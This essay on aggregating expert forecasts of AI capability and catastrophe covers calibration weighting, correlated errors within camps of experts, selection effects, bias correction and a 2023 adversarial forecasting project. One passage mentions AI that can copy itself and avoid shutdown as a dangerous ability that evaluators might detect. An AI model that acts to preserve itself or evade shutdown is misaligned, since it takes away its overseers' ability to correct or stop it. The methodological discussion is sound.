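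Cooke helped to write all of these evaluations, and earlier tests were less favorable. Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could be chance, and two studies by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng reached conflicting results. These tests held back one question at a time, which Cooke considers unfair to the weights. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads half the time, the two deserve equal weight. But if the investigator holds back one tail, the first expert looks four times as good, and the combined forecast gives that tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Holding back a head favors the second expert in the same way, so that head also gets 32%. Cooke's objection is sound, but it does not show how the method would perform on the long-range questions people care about, because the organizers rarely learn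 the answers.

The first difficulty in weighting AI experts is finding suitable calibration questions. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, point out that which experts to choose and how to combine them depend on how closely these questions relate to the real one. They also argue that experts judge uncertainty well only in tasks they can learn from, and mention a proposal to test long-range forecasters on short-range forecasts. That could work for the capability question, since AI test results arrive every few months. Nobody gets feedback on the catastrophe question, and accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to people's estimates of extinction risk.

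Another difficulty is that measuring experts' calibration takes many questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that ten questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Questions provide even less evidence when their answers share a cause. In a panel on political violence, eight of the 21 calibration questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016, so a single worldwide surge could have made an expert wrong on all eight.

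Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that 18 to 21 questions in three such panels gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though other plausible assumptions give figures from about 8 to 15. In simulations with related questions, Cooke's score failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to fail 5%. However, correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected score is too low for everyone, but it still tends to give the worst experts the least weight.

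### How many independent opinions a camp contains

The remaining option is to weight camps instead of people. The formula that shows how much a set of related forecasting questions is worth also applies to experts who share assumptions. Suppose the errors of n equally accurate experts each have variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average error is

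(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

because the sum includes n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As a camp grows, the number of independent opinions it counts as approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. If ρ is 0.3, no camp counts as more than 3.3 independent opinions, however many members it has. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for information sources in general and calls them "remarkably low".

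Suppose that 80 experts in one camp put the chance of catastrophe, given dangerous AI, at 5%, and 20 experts in another put it at 20%. Counting heads gives 8%. If ρ is 0.3 within each camp and the two camps' errors are unrelated, the effective numbers are

- for the larger camp: 80 / (1 + 79 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2
- for the smaller camp: 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3.0

Weighting the camps by these numbers gives (3.2 × 5% + 3.0 × 20%) / 6.2, or about 12%. The result depends on ρ as follows:

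| ρ within both camps | Larger camp counts as | Smaller camp counts as | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 44.7 | 16.8 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 12.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 12.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

Most of the change happens before ρ reaches 0.1, so the organizers don't need its exact value if it is the same in both camps. ρ matters much more if one camp's members think more alike than the other's. The combined forecast is about 7% when ρ is 0.1 in the larger camp and 0.6 in the smaller one, and about 17% when those values are reversed.

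The camps may also share some errors. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each camp and 0.1 between camps, the best combined forecast is still about 12%, but it is less certain because the 100 experts are worth 4.7 independent opinions instead of 6.2.

A camp can have a high ρ without being biased. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) modeled the correlation between judges' opinions and found that a central factor is the correlation among the pieces of information they use. Two people who read the same test results will make similar forecasts even if neither is committed to a research program.

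Evidence is mixed on whether accounting for correlation between experts' errors improves real forecasts. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined the panels in Delft's database and found that experts' errors were often correlated. In those cases, models that included the correlation made better forecasts. Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, used another model on 47 panels and found that allowing for correlation helped little, while correcting experts' systematic errors helped more. The answer may depend on the model. These panels were also not built around a dispute between camps, where we would expect shared errors to matter most.

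### Who decides what a camp is

The way experts are divided into camps can change the combined forecast, even if no expert changes their mind. Dividing the 80 experts into 40 academics and 40 company researchers, and treating the two groups' errors as unrelated, makes each group count as about 3.1 opinions and lowers the combined forecast from 12% to 10%. Dividing the 20 experts into two groups of 10 instead raises it to 14%.

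Very small camps gain the most from this weighting. With ρ at 0.3, a person whose view nobody else shares counts as one full opinion, which is as much as about 25 members of the larger camp combined. A weighting rule should not give people extra weight just for being unusual, even though such a person has sometimes noticed something everyone else missed.

The organizers can limit the damage by using publications and employers to assign experts to camps before seeing any forecasts. Where scored forecasts exist, they can also check whether the members of a supposed camp tend to miss the same questions in the same direction. If the members don't, the organizers shouldn't treat them as a camp when weighting forecasts. They can't run this check on the catastrophe question, so they should calculate the result under several ways of dividing the experts into camps and publish all the results.

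Experts also divide into different camps on the two questions. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, belongs with the builders on capability but with the worried researchers on catastrophe, so a single label would misclassify one of his answers.

### When people join a camp because they already agree

Weighting experts by camp makes sense if members of a camp share errors because they learned from the same people or sources. It can make a forecast worse if they formed their views separately and then joined others who agreed.

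Suppose 1,000 AI researchers independently estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. 700 put it at 2%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%, for an average of 7.4%. Then 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 30% of the third go into safety research. The safety camp has 47 members, who average 28%, while the other 953 researchers average 6.4%. Giving the two camps equal weight produces about 17%, more than twice the average of all 1,000 estimates. In this example, it is right to give each researcher equal weight, as long as the count includes those who considered the risk and chose to work on something else.

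The same thing happens in reverse at AI companies. People who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to apply and more likely to leave, so those who stay will be less worried on average, even if working there hasn't changed anyone's judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project is an extreme case, because its organizers chose participants who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, therefore doesn't measure how far apart a typical safety researcher and a typical skeptic are.

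Real camps probably involve both selection and influence. Jhrosenberg and colleagues looked for events that would change the minds of the project's participants, and one of the most informative for both groups was whether their own peers changed theirs, which suggests that influence matters. They think this is mostly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but ten colleagues who change their minds together may all be doing so for the same reason.

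### Correcting a camp's past errors

If a camp's forecasts have usually been too low, the obvious remedy is to raise its next one. With few outcomes, though, the average past error is mostly luck, so the organizers should apply only part of it:

correction = average past error × m / (m + k)

They then subtract the correction from the forecast. In the formula, m is the effective number of independent outcomes, and k is the variance of a single outcome around a well-calibrated forecast, divided by the variance of true biases among camps. A single yes-or-no outcome typically differs from a forecast of around 30% by about 45 percentage points. If camps' true biases are typically about 15 points, k is (45/15)² = 9. The 15 is an assumption, and larger biases would make k smaller.

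The four AI results in the 2022 tournament show why this matters. The domain experts' forecasts for them were about 75 points too low on average. Applying the whole correction would turn a forecast of 30% into 105%. If the four questions had a correlation of 0.6, they were worth 1.4 independent ones, and the share to apply is 1.4 / (1.4 + 9), or about 14%. The forecast rises by 10 points, to 40%. After 20 independent outcomes with the same average error, the correction would be 52 points. (Near 0% or 100%, it is better to adjust the odds, since adding 10 points to a forecast of 1% would multiply the risk by 11.)

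The correction should use errors the camp made while it held its present views. Superforecasters have already shifted their forecasts toward faster AI progress since 2022, so raising their current forecasts to account for that year's errors would partly correct for the same errors twice.

On the catastrophe question, m is zero, so the correction is also zero, even if there are good reasons to think that safety researchers overstate the risk or that builders understate it. Applying the correction from the capability question would be a mistake, because a camp's forecasts can be too low on one question and too high on the other.

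### Debate as an alternative

Forecasters would not need to weight experts by camp if the camps agreed, and in theory the camps should agree more than they do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from identical beliefs and their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them, but it notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice.

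The Forecasting Research Institute's project gave participants ample time to debate. They had eight weeks in April and May 2023 to read, write, and talk by video and online. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate doesn't account for all of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

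Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what humans have done to less intelligent species and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

The participants also searched for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving 95% of their disagreement. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave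 40%.

This was one group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and moderates might have moved further. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in similar projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and the other 41% or so said it was complicated. Organizers can learn from a debate whether people understand one another and which question they disagree about, but they are unlikely to come away with a single forecast.

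Forecasters then have to choose how to average the two groups' estimates, which can matter more than the weights. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another common method, multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives 1.7%. The ordinary average seems better here because the groups hold rival views of how the world works, and if each view has an even chance of being right, the risk is about 10%.

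### A procedure

1. Write the capability question and the catastrophe question in terms that every camp accepts, with a date, a description of the system and a definition of catastrophe.
2. Before collecting forecasts, sort people into camps separately for each question, and write down at least one other reasonable way to sort them.
3. Choose people at random from each camp, and add informed outsiders, as Tichy recommended for technology surveys.
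4. On capability, correct each camp's forecast for a fraction of its past error, and give somewhat more weight to people with good records.
5. On catastrophe, make no correction. Average the forecasts within each camp and combine the camps by their effective numbers, trying different values of ρ and the alternative camps.
6. Multiply the two results and publish the range as well as the central figure.

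Random selection matters because people who volunteer predictions may be unusual. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares Donald Michie's 1973 poll with predictions that experts had chosen to publish, and finds that those polled expected human-level AI much later. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the best-known members of a camp are a poor sample of it. The organizers should also be independent of the AI companies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for forecasting institutions in general.

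If step 4 gives 60% for capability, and the 100 experts in the earlier example answer the catastrophe question, the central figure is 60% × 12%, or about 7%. The unequal values of ρ give a range from about 4% to 10%. That may be precise enough, since a government that would act the same way at 4% and at 10% has no reason to argue about the weights. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project, for example, thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

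Step 5 makes the weakest assumption, that each camp's errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Weighting by effective numbers reduces errors of that kind, but it cannot remove an error that all the camps share, or one that always pushes a camp in the same direction. New results expose such errors in capability forecasts every few months. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check, because several years without one would be compatible with a risk of 2% or of 20%, and the catastrophe that would prove the low forecasts wrong is what the forecasts are meant to help prevent.
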